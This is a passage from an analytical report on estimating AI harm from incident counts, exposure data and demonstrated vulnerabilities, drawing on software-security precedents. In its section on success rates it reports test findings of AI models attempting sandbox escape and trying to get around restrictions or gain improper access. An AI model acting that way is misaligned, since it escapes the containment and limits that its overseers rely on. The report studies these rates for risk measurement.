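A biased source can still show a correct trend if the bias stays the same. Suppose a database records 1% of harms every year. If harms rise by 50%, from 10,000 to 15,000, the database's count will also rise by 50%, from 100 to 150. To estimate the trend, the analyst needs to know that the recorded share is constant, but doesn't need to know how large it is.

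That condition is hard to meet for AI. If harms double while the share that journalists cover halves, the count stays the same. The bias also stops cancelling out when a database changes its definition of an incident, a law creates a new duty to report, or a company gets better at detecting incidents.

Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether the most advanced general-purpose AI was becoming more reliable. From 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents grew about 3.8-fold and their index of use about 19-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by roughly 80%. They recalculated the ratio with one or two data sources left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. A single odd source therefore probably does not explain the fall, but a bias that affects several sources still could.

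The ratio combines harm per use with the probability of reporting, so it would also fall if a smaller share of harms were reported. The result also depends on the source. AIID incidents per dollar that businesses spent on AI models fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025, while OpenAI's content-moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. These measures cover different periods, and news coverage and company figures have different biases. Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional but not definitive, which is fair for an index with three yearly values.

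A trend can also mislead when the mix of users changes. In this invented example, a chatbot becomes twice as safe for both adults and teenagers.

| Users | Conversations, 2024 | Harms per million, 2024 | Conversations, 2025 | Harms per million, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 90 million | 10 | 120 million | 5 |
| Teenagers | 10 million | 100 | 80 million | 50 |
| Everyone | 100 million | 19 | 200 million | 23 |

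The overall rate rises from 19 to 23 because teenagers, who face a higher risk, make up a larger share of conversations in 2025. An analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the chatbot had become more dangerous. Separate rates for each group would show the improvement, but companies rarely publish the data needed to calculate them.

Reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were. In the data that Abraham and colleagues used, an average of 170 days passed between a self-driving incident and a report on it. Analysts can correct for this delay with nowcasting. If 20 incidents are known for a month, and in the past only half of a month's incidents were known by that stage, the estimate for the month is 40. The correction works only if new incidents come to light about as quickly as earlier ones did.

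### When to decline to estimate

Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or if experts can't agree on a range. They also decline to classify a trend if its direction is too uncertain. They did so for three of the questions they tried to answer.

| Question | Evidence on harm | Evidence on exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Data breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled attacks | Recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50 at large firms but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the sector | Number of attacks unknown |
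| Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors | A handful of documented cases a year | Share of US cities using the technology, projected from data that end in 2020 |
| People who lose money in deepfake investment scams | FBI complaints about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000 | Number of attempted scams unknown |

The apparent fall in breaches at large firms probably reflects changes in which organisations contributed data, and most of the sector's breaches involved firms of unknown size. An analyst could have confidently reported a rise or a fall, depending on which series they picked.

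Exposure is especially difficult to estimate for deliberate misuse because attackers don't report their attempts and many failed attacks leave no public record. For deepfake scams, Mengesha and colleagues could have used the number of US adults online as the exposure, but that number has been stable since 2023 and doesn't show how many people fraudsters approached. Only about 4,400 of the FBI's 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and the FBI had published no comparable figure for 2024. The researchers think scam attempts probably grew faster than losses, but they don't base a classification on that guess.

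Their restraint seems better justified than Abraham and colleagues' use of "endemic" to describe deepfakes in general. The two studies address different questions, but neither has a reliable count of how often people make or encounter deepfakes.

An analyst who declines to classify a trend can still report the known cases and name the missing data. For wrongful arrests involving facial recognition, the American Civil Liberties Union had documented 10 cases in eight US states through 2024, which is a minimum. The missing data are how many facial-recognition searches state and local police carry out and how many arrests follow from them. With those numbers for two periods and a consistent way of finding wrongful arrests, an analyst could estimate whether the risk per search was rising.

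## Estimating risk from demonstrated vulnerabilities

Demonstrations can help an analyst estimate harms that nobody has reported or that have yet to happen, though they don't belong in a count of harms. If researchers make a chatbot leak private messages in 40% of attempts, they have measured how often the attack works. The analyst still needs to know how many people will try it and how often a leak hurts someone.

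### From a successful test to expected harm

The missing steps can be written as a chain of four factors:

expected harms = uses × share of uses with an attempt × success rate × chance that a success causes harm

The invented figures below are for a chatbot with 10 million uses a year.

| | Starting point | Stronger attack, fewer attempts | Weaker attack, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uses with an attempt | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
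| Attempts | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Successes | 40 | 8 | 200 |
| Chance that a success causes harm | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected harms | 4 | 0.8 | 20 |

If the success rate doubles but attempts fall tenfold, perhaps because criminals have found an easier target, expected harms drop from 4 to 0.8. If the developer halves the success rate but someone publishes the attack in a form anyone can copy, expected harms rise to 20. A laboratory that only repeated its test would wrongly conclude that risk had risen in the first case and fallen in the second.

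The estimate is also no more certain than its least certain factor. If attempts could plausibly range from 1 in a million uses to 1 in 10,000, the starting estimate of 4 harms becomes a range of 0.4 to 40 harms, even if the laboratory measured the 40% precisely.

The factors can affect each other. An attack that works well attracts more attackers, and publishing a demonstration may encourage imitators and push the developer to fix the weakness. An analyst who changes one factor should therefore ask whether the others would stay the same.

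Accidents have no attacker, so the estimate replaces attempts with triggers, the circumstances in which the system can fail. For a car that misreads altered stop signs, the trigger is encountering one. For an AI scribe, every appointment is a trigger. In the imagined laboratory test described at the start, 4% of the scribe's notes contained invented drug use. If real appointments resemble the acted ones and 2.5% of the false notes harm a patient, 10 million appointments would lead to 10,000 harms. The laboratory's error rate is fairly useful for this estimate because the actors played ordinary consultations and did not look for rare failures.

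Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a similar formula. They multiply the probability that a system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of the harm to get an expected loss per decision. The formula has no term for attempts, so it suits a system that makes decisions all day better than an attack that someone has to choose to carry out.

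*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* mainly argues that the probability of a failure leading to harm depends on how easily a person can stop it. It describes a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded, and they handcuffed the student. A laboratory test of the detector would have recorded one false alarm, whether or not the school had a guard check the picture before police responded.

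Srivastava and Sah also try to work backwards from an accident, which is much less convincing. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty software. They assume a maximum possible loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm, and they infer that each software installation had a 98% chance of failing. But they treat one actual loss as the average loss. A firm whose installations fail once in a thousand times could have lost the same amount.

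### What a success rate measures

An attack success rate is of little use without the number of attempts it covers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding environments succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, so an analyst can't calculate the success rate for repeated attempts from the single-attempt rate. An analyst who uses the 63.0% figure in a chain of estimates must count campaigns of a hundred attempts, not single messages.

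Risk estimates depend on test conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the safeguards the company adds in its products. Those results are useful for comparing models, but they may overstate how often an attack would work in those products.

The 1.5% sandbox-escape rate that Mills reported for Opus 5.5 is even further from the rate in ordinary use, because the test tasks were impossible without an escape. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) confirms that the company had added impossible tasks to its alignment testing. Most customer tasks have a legitimate solution. If 1 real task in 1,000 were impossible in the same way, and the model behaved as it did in the tests, it would try to escape in 15 of every million tasks. Only some of those attempts would succeed, and fewer would affect anyone.

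Even the figure of 15 depends on the model never trying to escape when a legitimate solution exists, which a test made up of impossible tasks can't establish. Other tests give very different rates. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) found in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases.

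Measurements from real work are better evidence, but they are hard to compare with test rates. When Anthropic monitored internal use of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, it found attempts to get around restrictions or gain improper access in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This isn't directly comparable with the 1.5% test rate, because a completion is usually a single response and one run of an agent can contain hundreds. If each run had 200 completions, each with a 0.01% chance of such an attempt, about 2% of runs would contain at least one. The models and the behaviours also differ, so comparing the two figures can't show how much the tests overstate the rate in real work.

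### How software security separates flaws from attacks

Software security is the closest precedent because it has kept separate records of weaknesses and attacks for years. The CVE list gives each publicly known software flaw a number. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Federal agencies must fix every flaw in that catalogue by a deadline, according to *CVE Intelligence* (2026), a personal data site.

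The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a particular flaw in the next 30 days. The usual severity score instead rates how bad a flaw is, from 0 to 10. The two scores often diverge. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) counted about 3,700 flaws with a severity of 9 or more, and 95% of them had an EPSS score below 5%. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that a team using version 3 of EPSS could do a sixth of the work and cover as much risk as a team that fixed every flaw with a severity of 7 or higher.

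An alarming AI demonstration may likewise be a poor predictor of what attackers will do. But AI has no equivalent of EPSS, and building one would require extensive records of which demonstrated weaknesses attackers later used.

The share of software flaws that attackers exploit depends heavily on the definition. The most recent figure comes from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck. Cyentia's figure is higher partly because older flaws have had more time to attract attackers. The table's counts for CISA's catalogue come from *threatbook* (2026), another personal site.

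| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in CISA's catalogue, relative to all CVEs on 30 April 2026 | 0.5% (1,585 of 347,296) | *threatbook* |
| Flaws newly known to be exploited, relative to newly published CVEs, first half of 2026 | 1.4% | Garrity |
| Published flaws ever seen under attack | About 6% | Cyentia |

Garrity's 1.4% is a ratio between two different groups, because some of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited ones in those six months dated from earlier years. The ratio had peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. In its latest fall, the number of newly exploited flaws still rose by 10% from the previous half-year, but the number of published flaws rose by 45%.

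CISA's catalogue is narrower than VulnCheck's list and often slower. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* notes that its evidence of an attack can predate CISA's by days, months or years. Part of that evidence comes from "canaries", real vulnerable computers that VulnCheck puts online to see who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against these machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

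An attack on a canary is evidence that a real attempt worked, but it harms nobody. The 1.4% therefore measures exploitation, the step before harm. AI companies could use decoy accounts or documents in the same way, which would help them measure attempts without waiting for a victim to notice.

### Why the 1.4% may not transfer to AI

A CVE normally describes one flaw in particular versions of one product, whereas published attacks on chatbots are often variations on the same trick. If criminals adopt the trick, attacks described in dozens of papers could be in real use at once. It would therefore be a mistake to predict that criminals will use one or two of 100 published attacks on AI systems.

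Exploiting a software flaw often takes technical skill or a ready-made tool, while some attacks on chatbots need only ordinary language. That could make the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit higher for AI. But unlike breaking into a company's server, getting a chatbot to write an insult gives a criminal nothing to sell.

Missing evidence could make the share of AI vulnerabilities exploited by attackers look too low. Security companies watch networks for known attacks, but misuse of a chatbot happens in private conversations that only the developer can search. The share also doesn't apply to accidents, because they involve no attacker.

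Even in software security, exploitation can come months after publication, so an analyst who checks a new demonstration after a month and finds no attacks has checked too early. For the flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. However, attackers had used 23% of those flaws on or before the day the CVE appeared.

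Garrity's figures on flaws that AI tools found in ordinary software have a similar problem. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, which the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* rounds to 1%. Garrity compares this with the 1.4% for all flaws, but the 1.3% covers one group of flaws, many of them probably recent, and will rise if attackers exploit more of them.

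The same analysis covers Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used its models to look for software flaws. The company reported 23,019 findings, of which 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one. The exploitation rate should be calculated from at most 126 findings, because VulnCheck tracks attacks by CVE number and an attack on an unpublished finding would not show up in the comparison.

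### Reports of flaws in AI systems

An AI flaw report describes a weakness in an AI system, and the researcher usually sends it to the developer before publishing it. Some flaws fit easily into the CVE list because AI products contain ordinary software. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. Attackers used two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, to get into systems, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software.

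A chatbot that endorses a user's delusions after a long conversation is much harder to list. There may be no faulty line of code, the behaviour may change with the next update, and rival products may behave the same way.

McGregor divides AI events into security problems (the AI system is the target), misuse (someone intends harm), and accidents. Misuse becomes a security problem when a company hosts a model that is not supposed to answer the request. Whether an answer is a reportable flaw could therefore depend on whether the company forbids it.

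McGregor also observes that companies already cooperate on security flaws, but that records of accidents could expose them to product-liability claims. AI vulnerability databases will therefore probably contain more attacks than accidents, whichever does more harm. These databases are also scattered across organizations. McGregor's rough count includes about 5 bodies connected with vulnerability databases, 23 with incident reporting and 7 with AI or algorithmic incidents.

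To be useful for estimating risk, a flaw report should contain more than proof that an attack worked. The table lists the information needed for each factor in the chain.

| Factor | What the researcher can report | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | The product and version | The developer's figures on use |
| Attempts or triggers | The access, skill and money an attacker needs, or the conditions that cause the failure | The developer's logs, or decoys |
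| Success rate | All tries, including failures, and which safeguards were on | Repeat tests on the current version |
| Harm after success | What an attacker could gain or what a user might do next | Incident records and follow-up of affected people |

A database can publish most of this without the instructions for the attack. It should also link reports of the same attack and record when the developer fixed it, because an old success rate may describe a product that no longer exists. The AI Vulnerability Database, which CSET contrasts with incident collections, would suit these records, and each could link to any later incident involving the same weakness. Over several years, those links would let researchers calculate the share of recorded AI weaknesses that are later involved in incidents, for comparison with the 1.4% figure.

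### Where research and harm went different ways

Deepfakes are the best-documented example of researchers preparing for one kind of harm while others grew. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025, of which 389 addressed a specific threat.

| Threat | Papers | Share of 389 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
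| Fake audio, including cloned voices | 111 | 28.5% |
| Sexual images that people make of others they know | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes that spread through private messages | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live fakes, such as a cloned voice during a call | 0 | 0% |

Of 13 widely cited benchmarks, 10 covered video of public figures, and none covered live fakes or sexual images of private individuals. Most of the audio papers tested prerecorded audio, which is little help to someone receiving a phone call from a cloned voice.

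Raza contrasts this with harm data from 2022 to 2026. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks sexual images of children online, assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea in 2024, deepfakes affected more than 500 schools and thousands of people, and over 80% of identified suspects were minors. The same year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided one of 2024's major elections.

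The chain offers a plausible explanation. To swing an election, a fake video has to persuade many voters before anyone debunks it. A cloned voice has to persuade only one worried parent, and a fake nude can humiliate a pupil even if every classmate knows it is fake. So a technically successful fake is much more likely to cause harm in the cases that researchers neglected. There were also early clues, such as the Reddit user who gave deepfakes their name in 2017 and mainly put celebrities' faces into pornography without their consent.

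Raza's comparison has weaknesses. The papers are about detection, so counting them measures what researchers worked on, not how many attacks they demonstrated. The search also found few papers from security and human-computer interaction conferences, where work on sexual images is more likely to appear. The harm figures use different units, and the count of abuse videos depends partly on how hard people look for them. Raza argues that better counting would widen the gap, because voice fraud and sexual images in private chats are the harms most likely to go uncounted.

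The claim about elections is harder to test. It is hard to prove why voters chose as they did, so the lack of a documented case is weaker evidence than it sounds. The claim also covers only video. An audio recording released just before Slovakia's 2023 election is the best-known possible exception, and results from 2024 don't show what better tools will do in later elections. Still, the evidence is good enough to conclude that the amount of research on a threat was a poor predictor of the harm it would do.

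*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* looks for harms that tests of a model alone would miss. The researchers coded the failure most directly involved in each of the paper's 1,331 child-related incidents.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

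Some of these harms would be very hard to detect in a standard test. At a school in Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nudes of girls who had never used it. A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. The researchers point out that many tests judge one message at a time, but a conversation can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule.

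The data don't fully support the title, though. The study does not compare any system's benchmark scores with its incidents, so it can't show that the systems had passed their tests. Coders also agreed only moderately on the type of failure (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers treat those results as provisional. The 59% figure is best read as a reason to test whole products in the places where children use them.

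### What silence proves

Many demonstrated vulnerabilities have no known victims. How reassuring that is depends on how much the affected system has been used and how likely someone would have been to report a harm.

Suppose each use has the same probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. The probability of no harm in n uses is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

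(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three is a shortcut for setting an upper limit on the rate of harm when none has been found. If a developer thoroughly checks a million uses and finds no harms, the true rate is unlikely to be above 3 per million and could be zero.

Most developers and databases have received no reports but have not checked a million uses for harm, so under-reporting raises the upper bound on actual harms. If people report 5% of harms, the upper bound on reported harms is still 3 per million, but the bound on actual harms is 3 / 0.05, or 60 per million. If they report 1%, the bound on actual harms is 300 per million.

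The chatbot in the first table shows that an absence of reports can be weak evidence that no harm occurred. It is expected to cause 4 harms in 10 million uses. At a 5% reporting rate, that produces an average of 0.2 reports a year, so the chance of a year with no reports is about 82%. An analyst who saw no reports that year could rule out more than about 60 harms, but could not rule out 4.

A lack of reported harm is even weaker evidence of safety when an attack has rarely been tried. If a million uses included only 10 attempts, and a thorough check found that none caused harm, each attempt could still have up to a 26% chance of causing harm, at 95% confidence. (This figure comes from the exact formula, which is better for numbers this small than 3 / n, which would give 30%.) The first million uses would therefore be a poor guide to how much harm to expect if criminals then discovered the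 attack and made 10,000 attempts.

The rule also assumes that uses are alike and independent. A million conversations from 2,000 healthy adults provide much less evidence about vulnerable teenagers than a million independent conversations with such teenagers would. A check that seems thorough may also miss incidents. Anthropic later discovered a break-in that its first search of test transcripts had missed.

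When there has been only one case, a similar calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7 / n. One of Glasswing's 126 published CVEs has been exploited, so the bound is 3.7%. This evidence does not show that attackers are less interested in those flaws than in others.

### When to act before anyone is harmed

Waiting for victims before acting makes sense when early harms are likely to be small, visible and reversible. If a chatbot sometimes recommends the wrong bus, its developer can count complaints and then decide whether to act. Waiting makes much less sense when the first harm could be a death or a large leak of medical records, or when victims would probably never learn what happened.

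Software security already works this way to some extent. According to Garrity, a CISA directive recommends patching the most urgent flaws in as little as three days. Urgency depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much technical damage it could do, and whether the affected system is publicly exposed. Only the first factor requires an attack to have happened.

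A developer can make a similar decision about an AI system without a precise estimate of risk. Suppose a fix costs $200,000 and would prevent a possible loss of $50 million. The fix is worth its cost if the probability of that loss is above 0.4% ($200,000 divided by $50 million). The analyst only has to judge whether the probability that the demonstrated vulnerability leads to that loss is plausibly above 0.4%. It probably is if attackers need only a free account, the attack works on the current version with its safeguards on, and the product holds the records of a million patients.

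An assessment of a safeguard should include what users lose. Anthropic temporarily widened its safety margin against attempts to bypass Opus 5.5's safeguards on cyberattacks because of the model's capabilities, although it had not found evidence of a bypass of critical severity. It was also working to reduce false positives, which can block harmless requests.

A serious objection is that this reasoning can justify almost anything. If someone claims a possible loss of $50 billion instead of $50 million, the threshold falls from 0.4% to 0.0004%, and hardly anyone can show that a risk is smaller than that. Researchers and companies can also choose which frightening scenarios to demonstrate. Money and attention spent on those scenarios can't go to harms that are already happening, and deepfake research is a good example of this.

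The objection is strong against expensive or permanent measures based on a single test, but weaker against a cheap fix for a weakness that outsiders can reproduce. One way to limit the problem is to require anyone proposing a measure to give evidence for each factor in the chain and say which parts are guesses. A severe possible outcome should not excuse the lack of a plausible account of who would attempt the attack or how it would hurt anyone.

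That requirement does not fully answer the objection, because for an unprecedented harm the evidence on attempts may unavoidably be a guess. In that case, a developer can start with a measure that is easy to reverse, such as turning off one feature, and set a date to review it. Because an absence of harm while the feature is off will not show that the feature was safe, the review should rely on new tests and on logs of blocked attempts.
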